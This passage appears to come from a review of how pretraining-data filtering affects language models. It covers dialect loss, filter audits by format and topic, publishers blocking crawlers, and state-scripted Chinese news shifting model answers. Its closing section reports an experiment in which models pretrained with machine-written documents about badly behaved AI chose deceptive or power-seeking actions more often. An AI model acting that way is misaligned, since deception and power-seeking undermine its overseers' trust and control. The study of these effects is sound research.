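The gap is large, but it comes from a list of forbidden words. Some of them are slurs that Black or gay speakers also use among themselves in a friendly way, and a word list blocks them regardless of how they are meant. As with other harm filters, the result has little bearing on editorial norms.

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues found large differences among four harm filters, two of them word lists and two classifiers. The list of sexual terms, a version of the one used for C4, caught 76.8% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, the gap described earlier. It also caught a larger share of the flagged sentences about women (61.4%) than about men (47.3%). The list of slurs caught a smaller share for transgender people (3.5%) than for cisgender people (5.7%). The two classifiers treated transgender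 and cisgender people almost alike.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show which group lost more text. Suppose a crawl contained 1,000 sentences about each group, and the four filters together flagged 100 about transgender people and 200 about cisgender people. The sexual word list would have removed about 77 of the sentences about transgender people and 97 of those about cisgender people. The published percentages would be the same, but more sentences about cisgender people would have been removed. The audit shows that the word list is the main reason sentences about transgender people are flagged. To show that these sentences are removed more often overall, the researchers would also have to count the ones that passed.

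The sexual word list caught 99.3% of flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans, the most striking figure for any region. Stranisci and colleagues give only a minimum group size, 50 sentences per region, and their error margins treat sentences from the same page as independent. A few repetitive adult sites could produce this result, so it is weak evidence about how filters treat a whole region.

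The two annotators were linguistics students. They would have kept 88.5% of the text in their sample that the filters had flagged, and they agreed with each other on 85% of their judgements. They often wanted to keep sentences that gave practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine a wart, which one classifier had flagged as toxic.

### How much African American Language remains

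Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language in 12 open collections, plus FineWeb-Edu for comparison. They used the same detector as Dodge's team and examined samples of the four largest collections. Some of the results were:

| Collection | Share of documents marked as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
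| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the American population and conclude that African American Language is badly underrepresented. But many of its speakers write in standard English when they publish, so a better comparison would be the share in the unfiltered crawl, which is not in the table. Even in RedPajama-v2, which was lightly filtered, the share was below 0.2 percent, so most of the scarcity may come from what people put on the web and what the crawler collects.

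Comparing a filtered collection with its unfiltered source is a fairer test of filtering. FineWeb-Edu, which its developers made by filtering FineWeb, has about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share of African American Language. If the detector is right, this modern filter removed nearly all of the small amount in FineWeb.

But the detector is often wrong. Three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics or computing, read 1,054 of the C4 texts that it had marked. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts marked with 50–60% confidence, but in only 23% of those marked with at least 90% confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted to remove that kind of clutter, so the thirtyfold drop may partly reflect successful cleaning. The same problem affects the 42%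 loss in C4, because lyrics and keyword lists often contain obscenities.

Text in these collections that did use the dialect was often unnatural too. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker, and most of those seemed to be machine-written. Others came from companies imitating Black slang in their advertising. At least 12% of the documents that the detector marked in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this text would learn more about how rappers and advertisers write than about how people talk at home. The annotators also rated whether texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no more than they would have by chance, so the reported rate of 24.5% means little.

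Deas and colleagues took pages that the detector confidently assigned to African American Language and an equal number that it assigned to White-aligned English. They ran 16 filters on both groups, including quality filters, language detectors and a toxicity classifier. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower average scores to the African American Language pages.

Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising if an encyclopedia's formal style is what leads filters to remove dialect. One possible explanation is that the detector had picked up many pages about musicians, which scored well because of their subject. Lucy's team found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave especially high scores to pages about music.

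The comparison has other weaknesses. It used only pages on which the detector was at least 80% sure, but annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the detector's choices in that range in C4. The pages marked as African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters favour long pages. In a second experiment, the researchers used more clearly identified sources, including transcripts of recorded speech. Eleven of the 16 filters preferred the transcripts to both tweets and song lyrics. This suggests that filters don't penalise every form of the dialect equally, but the experiment included no White-aligned texts for comparison.

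Many filters give lower scores to pages that the standard detector associates with Black Americans, and C4's word list removes such pages far more often. How much ordinary writing by Black Americans the filters remove is unknown, because the detector can't reliably find it. The evidence therefore supports a more cautious claim than the one made by Ziems and colleagues, who write that the usual pipeline "effectively filters out minority dialects".

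### Older and newer filters

The best-known of these results come from old filters. C4's word list dates from 2019 and GPT-3's filter from 2020, and the newest quality filter in Lucy's audit came from the first LLaMA model, in 2023. The school newspaper study is therefore good evidence about one influential filter and others modeled on it, but weak evidence about a current model whose developers defined quality differently.

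Deas and colleagues ran dialect tests on newer filters. The 16 they tested included the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and two methods that prompt a language model to rate each page. Developers still use this generation of filters. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's English training data, along with a version of DCLM that had also been filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Pages in that version had to meet two definitions of quality. Lucy's and Deas's teams both tested filters one at a time, so their results may understate what filters remove when used in sequence.

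These audits predate the multi-score filter behind CuraWeb and the one Reflection built for its Beam model. Neither the school newspaper test nor the comparison of occupations covers FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. A filter that rewards educational value might well favour newspapers from schools in educated areas, but it might also give low scores to the political reporting that GPT-3's filter scored highly.

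### Dialect at other stages of the process

Models could handle a dialect badly even if no filter had removed it. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models process pairs of texts that mean the same thing in Standard American English and in African American Language. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words. The African American Language texts needed about 0.07 more pieces per word. The extra pieces would take a little more computation to process and might make the text harder for a model to interpret correctly.

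Yang tested whether tokenization caused the difference in performance by giving nine models reasoning problems split into single characters. If tokenization were the cause, this should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the two varieties. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, so the difference probably comes from what the models had learned.

Base models also predicted the dialect less well. The typical probability they gave each next token was about 43% lower for reasoning problems in African American Language than for the standard versions. Yang then calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. Two versions of the same problem should change them in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the pairs averaged 0.35, while unrelated problems in standard English averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard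 text had almost the same effect as changing the dialect.

That result would be expected from models trained on little African American Language, but it doesn't show that filters were responsible. The experiments didn't involve testing filters or training models. A lack of dialect writing on the web would have the same effect, and mathematics problems written in the dialect are unusual even for its speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a related preference in finished models. Five of six favored standard English when continuing a tweet written in the dialect.

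### Whether a filter expresses a language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a language ideology. In their view, GPT-3's filter treats the writing of wealthy, urban and educated people as more valuable. They trace this preference to the people who write the reference texts. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and few live in rural areas. A 2016 survey found that 71% of Reddit's users were male.

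The ideology must belong to the developers who chose the program's examples or to the wider culture that made the choice seem obvious, since a program has no beliefs. Unequal results alone don't prove that anyone held such a belief. For example, filters rank home inspectors' pages at the bottom even though no developer has a low opinion of how home inspectors write. Developers' statements about what they are trying to remove are stronger evidence. The team behind one multilingual classifier listed informal prose alongside noise.

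Judging filters by whether they improve a model's test results doesn't free them from ideology, because choosing the tests involves the same kind of judgement as choosing the reference texts. MiniCPM4's developers used test results to choose their examples of good text. Deas's team argues that the tests themselves probably contain almost no African American Language, so removing it from the training data doesn't lower a model's scores. The team didn't count how much dialect the tests contain, but the same reasoning applies to any variety that a test leaves out.

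A preference for educated English is also different from the objectivity norm, since a careful, balanced account in African American Language would meet the norm without fitting the preference. The dialect audits show that filters can reduce the range of voices in training text, which is the most modest claim about the filters' influence. The audits did not measure whether the remaining pages were more neutral.

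People who write in a dialect would not always want filters to keep more of their text. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather not have their pages used for training. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk, and they cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own variety, which requires training it on authentic examples.

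## Audits of which sources and kinds of text remain

Lucy and colleagues found that a copy of GPT-3's filter kept pages from news sites at a higher rate than pages on any other subject. But two widely used newer filters, the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, both reduce the share of news articles and increase the share of encyclopedia-style articles. These findings come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed audit of what kinds of text these filters keep.

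### Sorting pages by topic and format

The researchers started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and cut them to 200 billion by applying simple rules and removing duplicates. They then drew up 24 topics, such as politics and health, and 24 formats, such as news article and tutorial. Each page gets one topic and one format, so a recipe is labeled as food by topic and as a tutorial by format.

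Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, labelled 80,000 pages. A much smaller classifier was trained first on a million labels that took less compute to produce, then on Llama's. On pages where Llama's confidence in the format was at least 75%, the classifier's label matched Llama's 91.8% of the time. Llama's confidence was below 75% on a fifth of pages, so the shares below are approximate.

The category definitions affect how to interpret the results. A news article is a journalist's report on current events, published by a news organisation. Editorials count as nonfiction writing, along with essays, long profiles, memoirs and obituaries. The comment section category includes discussion forums. A knowledge article is "written in an objective and neutral style" and comes from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or from a reputable source.

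Wettig and colleagues scored the whole collection with each filter and kept the top-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15%. An appendix gives the share of text in each format before and after:

| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
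| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Press releases and other organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

These shares imply that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 63% of the text in knowledge articles and 11% in news articles, while DCLM's kept about 29% and 6.5%. Personal blogs remained the largest format in both filtered collections.

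The two filters would treat the invented forum post about the swimming pool differently. FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly halved the share of comment sections and forums, while DCLM's raised it by half, perhaps because its examples of good text included Reddit explanations. DCLM's filter also nearly tripled the share of creative writing. These increases don't fit a general rule that filters remove personal or informal voices.

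The filters differ in a similar way on topics. FineWeb-Edu's filter nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology, to 15.8%, and cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. Politics rose only from 7.9% to 8.5% under that filter, but reached 12.4% under DCLM's. News articles made up just 3.9% of DCLM's selection. Even if all of them were about politics, more than two-thirds of the political text would come from other formats, such as essays, blogs and forums.

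A filter can also reduce news overall while favouring certain kinds of it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training collections, found that explanatory and news articles about science and health were among the pages most likely to get a high quality rating. A filter designed to select teaching material may rate such articles higher than a report on a council vote.

The rise in knowledge articles is this audit's most favourable evidence for the claim that filters pass on editorial norms. It suggests the norms of encyclopedias more than those of newsrooms, since the share of news reports fell while the category that contains editorials grew. But the format label doesn't measure whether each page is neutral. The labelling model received each page's web address as well as its text, so it could have classified a Wikipedia article by its address, whether or not the article was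 balanced.

### Replacing a filter with its mix of topics and formats

A filter changes how much of each kind of text a collection contains and also selects among pages of the same kind. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues calculated the mix of topics and formats that each filter produced. They built new collections with the same mix but drew the pages within each category at random. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each collection.

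The researchers averaged the models' scores on nine tests of knowledge and common sense. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, using text from the collection before quality filtering.

| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity on text without quality filtering |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% | 14.7 |
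| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8% | 12.5 |

The mix of subjects and formats alone recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these tests therefore came from supplying more of certain categories, such as science and academic writing. DCLM's benefit depended more on which pages its filter chose within each category.

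Training on the pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter selected raised perplexity by 2.6 points, but the change in the mix of categories accounted for only 0.8 of them. Within each category, then, the filter must have picked pages whose language differed considerably from the average, though this added little to the test scores.

That difference could come partly from a preference for detached writing, for example if the filter kept a dry blog post about an election and discarded an angry one. It could also come from spelling, length or vocabulary. Wettig and colleagues suggest that their categories miss features such as misspellings and factual errors. They did not compare the tone of the pages each filter kept and discarded, so the audit does not show whether either filter selects for an editorial manner.

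Developers can also set the mix themselves instead of accepting the one a filter produces. When the researchers did this and used FineWeb-Edu's filter only to choose pages within each category, the average score rose to 56.2%.

### How much text comes from established publishers

Lists of the largest websites in a collection can make news look more dominant than it is. Dodge and colleagues ranked the sites in C4, Google's 2019 web collection, by how much text each supplied. Google's patent archive came first. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, scientific publishers, the document-sharing site Scribd and a stock-tipping site.

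Even the patent archive supplied well under 1% of C4, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). OpenWebText was far more concentrated, with the BBC alone supplying 1.5% of its documents. The sample that Wettig and colleagues used was widely spread, like C4, with about 18,500 websites supplying more than 1,000 documents each and another 14.7 million supplying fewer. A newspaper can therefore rank near the top of a list of the largest sources and still make up a tiny part of the text.

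In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) first removed from FineWeb-Edu all sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then removed any remaining text from a list of 1,158 news publishers, which took out about 4% more. Even if everything removed in the first step had come from those publishers, they would have supplied only about 12% of the collection, far from a majority, though the list doesn't include every news organisation.

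A study of an older collection, OpenWebText, produced a higher estimate. Two executives at Ziff Davis, a digital media company, found that 15 premium publishers supplied nearly 10% of the web addresses in a copy of the collection, as reported in Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024). Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, presented the study as support for discussions about publishers' rights and licensing. Both organisations have a financial interest in showing that AI developers depend on publishers' work.

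The estimate is plausible for OpenWebText, whose largest sources were mostly news sites. Fifteen companies account for a tenth of the addresses, which is certainly more than their share of all websites. But the figure reflects what Reddit users linked to, not what a quality classifier selected from the wider web. It also doesn't carry over to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM.

Li and colleagues compared DCLM and Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, by subject rather than by publisher. They sorted 50 million documents from each collection into 26 subjects and calculated the entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly the documents are spread. The entropy for Common Crawl corresponds to about 22 equally common subjects, compared with 20 for DCLM, 17 for Dolma 3 and 13 for FineWeb-Edu, where the three largest subjects held 48.2% of the documents. FineWeb-Edu's filter thus narrows the subject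 matter much more than DCLM's does, as the audit by Wettig and colleagues suggests it would.

Text from news organisations also varies in how closely it follows the norms of American newsrooms. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, though the count doesn't show what share of those datasets they make up. An article from a government-controlled outlet can have the quotations and detached tone of a wire report while promoting the government's position, and a model trained on it would learn from both the style and the position.

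Outside English, a few publishers can supply a large part of the text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that regional sites of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, broadcasters funded by the US government, account for a significant share of the documents in some languages. For smaller languages, the main source is often religious. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2* (2025), more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly from Bible sites. A model's default style in these languages might therefore reflect religious writing more than journalism.

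Web prose is also only part of a current model's pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists English web pages as 35% of the pretraining text for Reflection's Beam model, about the same share as computer code, and scientific and technical material as another 24%. If news articles made up 9% of Beam's English web text, as they did in the sample before quality filtering, they would account for about 3% of all its pretraining text.

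### What publishers withhold before filtering starts

A filter can only select from pages that a crawler has collected, and many news publishers now refuse access. They do this mainly through robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers that a site's owner wants to keep out, though compliance is voluntary. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, describe blocking as a strategic response to predictions that AI would reduce publishers' readership and revenue.

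*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation. Among the sites that were online and had a usable file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI crawler.

The figures for Common Crawl's own crawler matter most for open collections. The share of reputable sites that barred it rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The gap remained among sites of similar popularity outside the 10,000 most visited, though popularity might explain part of it, since large sites have more staff to manage crawler rules.

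Some sites also block a crawler's requests, regardless of the rules in their file. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block them. The two groups therefore differ much more in their stated rules than in this kind of blocking.

Sites' refusals of AI crawlers have so far changed the available training text only modestly. Common Crawl follows a site's rules at the time it visits, so pages it collected before the site opted out can stay in the archive. Fan and colleagues therefore applied the January 2025 rules to older pages. Removing the sites that refused made news articles somewhat less common and personal blogs more common, but otherwise hardly changed the mix of topics and formats.

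A newspaper's prose can stay in a collection after the newspaper's own site is removed, because other sites republish its articles. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for long runs of text that matched pages from *The New York Times*. They found matches in 0.354% of documents before the removal and 0.267% afterwards. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

Publishers are now trying to remove older pages too. In April 2026 their trade group, the News/Media Alliance, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. The letter urged the archive to honour requests to delete their content, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). If Common Crawl did so, future versions of open collections could lose articles from the years before blocking became common. Developers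 that also use other suppliers might still have the text. Reflection, for example, drew on third-party crawls as well as Common Crawl for its 245 billion raw pages.

Licensing deals return some news to training data. In 2024 News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 *The New York Times* agreed to let Amazon use its articles, including for training models, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Some other agreements mainly let a chatbot quote or summarise articles in its answers, which need not affect pretraining.

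A developer that licenses articles for training can add them directly, without relying on a quality classifier to select them from a crawl, and can choose how often to repeat them. Audits of open collections don't cover these additions, so the companies with the largest licensing budgets may train on considerably more established journalism than the figures for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM suggest.

### Whether filters could favour imitations of news

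If reputable publishers withdraw and unreliable ones stay, a filter that rewards a news-like style may select a higher proportion of imitations. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages from reputable news sites and 100 from misinformation sites that write in the same style. If the filter scores both groups equally, misinformation makes up 9% of the news-like text it keeps. If each group then withdraws at the rate at which it barred Common Crawl's crawler in May 2025, about 517 reputable pages and 97 misinformation pages remain, and misinformation's share rises to 16%.

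This inference combines separate findings, and none of the studies described here tested it directly. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data. The assumption of equal scores is based on Gururangan and colleagues' test of their copy of GPT-3's filter. The example also assumes that every site supplies the same amount of text and that no other site republishes the missing articles.

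The risk would be greatest with a filter that strongly favours news, as the copies of older filters did. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters reduce the share of news articles, which should limit the risk, though they might still score a well-written false article above a poorly written true one. Developers can also exclude known misinformation sites by web address.

Researchers could check this with FineWeb, which records each page's address and the crawl it came from. They could compare the reliability ratings of news sites in crawls from before 2023 with those in later crawls, before and after applying a filter.

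## Experiments that change the training text and measure the model

Audits can show which publishers' text is in a collection, but not what a model learns from it. To measure that, researchers have to change the training text, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with news written under Chinese government direction. The paper also includes five other studies that trace such text from the web to commercial chatbots.

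### State-scripted news from China

The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for wording from these articles in the 189 million Chinese-language pages of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They counted a page as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state article.

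About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, matched. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The matching pages outnumbered those from the Chinese Wikipedia site by about 41 to one. Only 12% of them came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites by web address would miss most of the text.

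OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether their models had memorised phrases typical of the state articles. It gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. Depending on the model, 3% to almost 10% of the continuations did, a rate at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably trained on such text, though memorising a phrase doesn't necessarily affect their answers to political questions.

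In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs. The first run used scripted news. The second used unscripted articles from state-controlled outlets, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length. The third used ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length. The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same post-training in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had not received the extra pretraining.

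After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

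The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is more informative than the 80% figure. Both sets came from state-controlled outlets and covered similar topics in the same years, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference. The government's instructions about how to present events appear to have affected the model's answers, which is good evidence that an institution can influence a model it doesn't control.

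The size of the effect in a commercial model is harder to judge. The 80% figure is how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The model was also trained on the state articles at the end of its pretraining, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over more to Japanese than to Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese.

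For commercial models, the team compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that they couldn't tell which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing. With a language model as judge, four commercial models showed the same tendency, from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The tendency also appeared with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

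The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the models' descriptions differed little between the two languages or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

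These comparisons between languages can't prove that state media caused the gap. People who write in Chinese may be kinder to China for other reasons, and a competitive press may publish more bad news about its own government. But the pattern has persisted in newer models. Waight and colleagues repeated several of the studies with newer models on their companion website. Good Authority, a political science site, published results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, and the answers again favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

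### Why adding propaganda is not the same as filtering

The Llama experiment gave a model thousands of articles of a kind it had hardly seen, whereas a quality filter only changes the proportions of existing text. Suppose 10% of a crawl is detached, attributed prose, and a filter keeps 30% of this prose but only 10% of everything else. Detached prose then makes up 25% of the result (0.03 out of 0.12). That is a large increase, but the model would have seen plenty of such prose without the filter, and three-quarters of its training text would still be of other kinds.

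A government script sets the conclusions that newspapers print, often in identical words, while the objectivity norm governs how reporters handle a subject. Two reports that follow the norm can support opposite conclusions. A model may learn a repeated claim much more easily than a procedure that produces no fixed wording.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and confined largely to one country. English-language journalism produces a lot of text, but English is neither scarce in the training data nor confined largely to one country. Journalism's phrasing is consistent in small ways, such as "said" and "according to", but newspapers don't repeat one account of an event the way scripted articles do.

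In the Chinese experiment, scripted news made the model take the government's side more often, whereas a model that had learned the objectivity norm would take sides less often. The result is more relevant to source authority, because the model came to repeat an official account as fact. American newspapers also rely heavily on officials, but they usually attribute what officials tell them. A model that reads "the council said repairs would cost $1.2 million" might learn to state the figure as fact or to attribute it to the council. The Chinese experiment can't show which.

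### Models trained on news, opinion or newspapers

Myntti and colleagues made a more drastic change in their register study. They trained each model from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of a single register, and kept the design and size (1.71 billion parameters) the same. They removed duplicates from the source text but skipped further cleaning, which might have affected some registers more than others. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was as follows:

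| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |

Only advertising, machine translations and lyrics produced worse models than news. The opinion category includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons. Adding it to a mixture of descriptions and instructions raised accuracy from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study, although developers might not expect such text to be valuable. Adding narrative text as well lowered accuracy slightly, to 47.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

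A Norwegian study seems to contradict the result for news, but it tested something different. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, measured how text controlled by publishers affects Norwegian models. Adding books and newspapers to the training mixture tended to improve performance on a varied set of tasks, while adding fiction seemed to lower it. The Norwegian team added newspapers to other text, whereas the news model in the register study was trained almost entirely on news. Norwegian also has much less web text than English, so a newspaper archive probably adds more that a model couldn't learn elsewhere.

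Both studies mainly measured ability. The nine tests in the register study cover areas such as school science, everyday physical reasoning and general knowledge. They don't measure how readily a model gives its opinion on a topic like abortion.

The register results bear on the claim about filters because some developers, such as the MiniCPM4 team, now choose text by its effect on test scores. If English news lowers those scores when it displaces other text, these developers have a reason to include less of it, whatever they think of journalism.

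### Web addresses and a model's manner of writing

A base model matches its voice to the prompt. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly a source's name can affect that voice. During the first 90% of training, they put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. For comparison, they trained another 1.6-billion-parameter model on the same collection without the domains.

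The team then had the models write 4,096 passages with no prompt, and repeated this with Wikipedia's address as the only prompt. A separate program scored the passages for toxicity, such as insults and obscenity. The address lowered the average score of both models, but more for the model that had trained with addresses. The ordinary model had therefore also learned to connect Wikipedia's address with milder text, presumably because the address appears in the text of many web pages.

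Adding an address to the prompt also changed test results. The model trained with addresses correctly answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions with no address in the prompt, 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, helped. That address had no pages for the model to imitate, so the model must have responded to the words in the name.

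In another version, the researchers replaced each site's address in the training text with a meaningless string, the same one every time. The model's average test score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses and a point higher than with ordinary training. So the benefit came from grouping pages by source, and the model didn't need to know which sources were respected.

These results make it more plausible that a filter could shift a model's default voice but have little effect when a user asks for a forum post. However, the toxicity scores are a poor measure of neutrality, because a polite column arguing for lower taxes takes a side without being toxic. Gao and colleagues also did not study post-training, so it is unclear whether the association between a web address and a manner of writing affects a finished assistant.

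### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an older paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested political opinion directly. They continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit, all about equal in size. The centrist Reddit text came from forums that weren't about politics. Before and after this training, they measured each model's responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

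Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. In the most extreme case, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, where lower scores are more liberal. Most shifts were small. News moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.61, compared with 1.60 and 0.90 for Reddit.

News may have had less effect because reporters state fewer opinions, which would fit the objectivity norm, or because the model had already been trained on more text of that kind. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because its method left little room for a neutral response. RoBERTa had to fill the gap in a sentence of the form "I … with this statement". GPT-2 could write freely, but the researchers discarded replies when the program that classified agreement had low confidence, which probably removed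 many noncommittal ones. A model that had become less likely to take a position could therefore have shown no change.

### Text about AI and behaviour after post-training

The experiments described so far leave open whether a change in pretraining survives full post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that it can. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. One model received this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text, and repeated other pages to keep the amount of training text equal. Two more received the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

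The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned. These are the results before post-training:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
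| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI changed the models' choices more than removing text did. The effect carried over to scenarios that the added documents did not cover, unlike the effect of adding text about badly behaved AI.

All four models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of changing about 1% of the pretraining text persisted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

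The result gives some indirect support to the idea that models can learn editorial norms from training text. The word list removed text by topic, and the added documents described how an AI should act in particular situations and explained why. A newspaper article about a swimming pool contains no instruction for a chatbot to keep its views to itself. A model would have to learn that habit from the reporter's example and then apply it to its own role as an assistant.

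The difference may also have survived post-training because the safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training that directly rewarded even-handed answers might remove any difference a filter had made.

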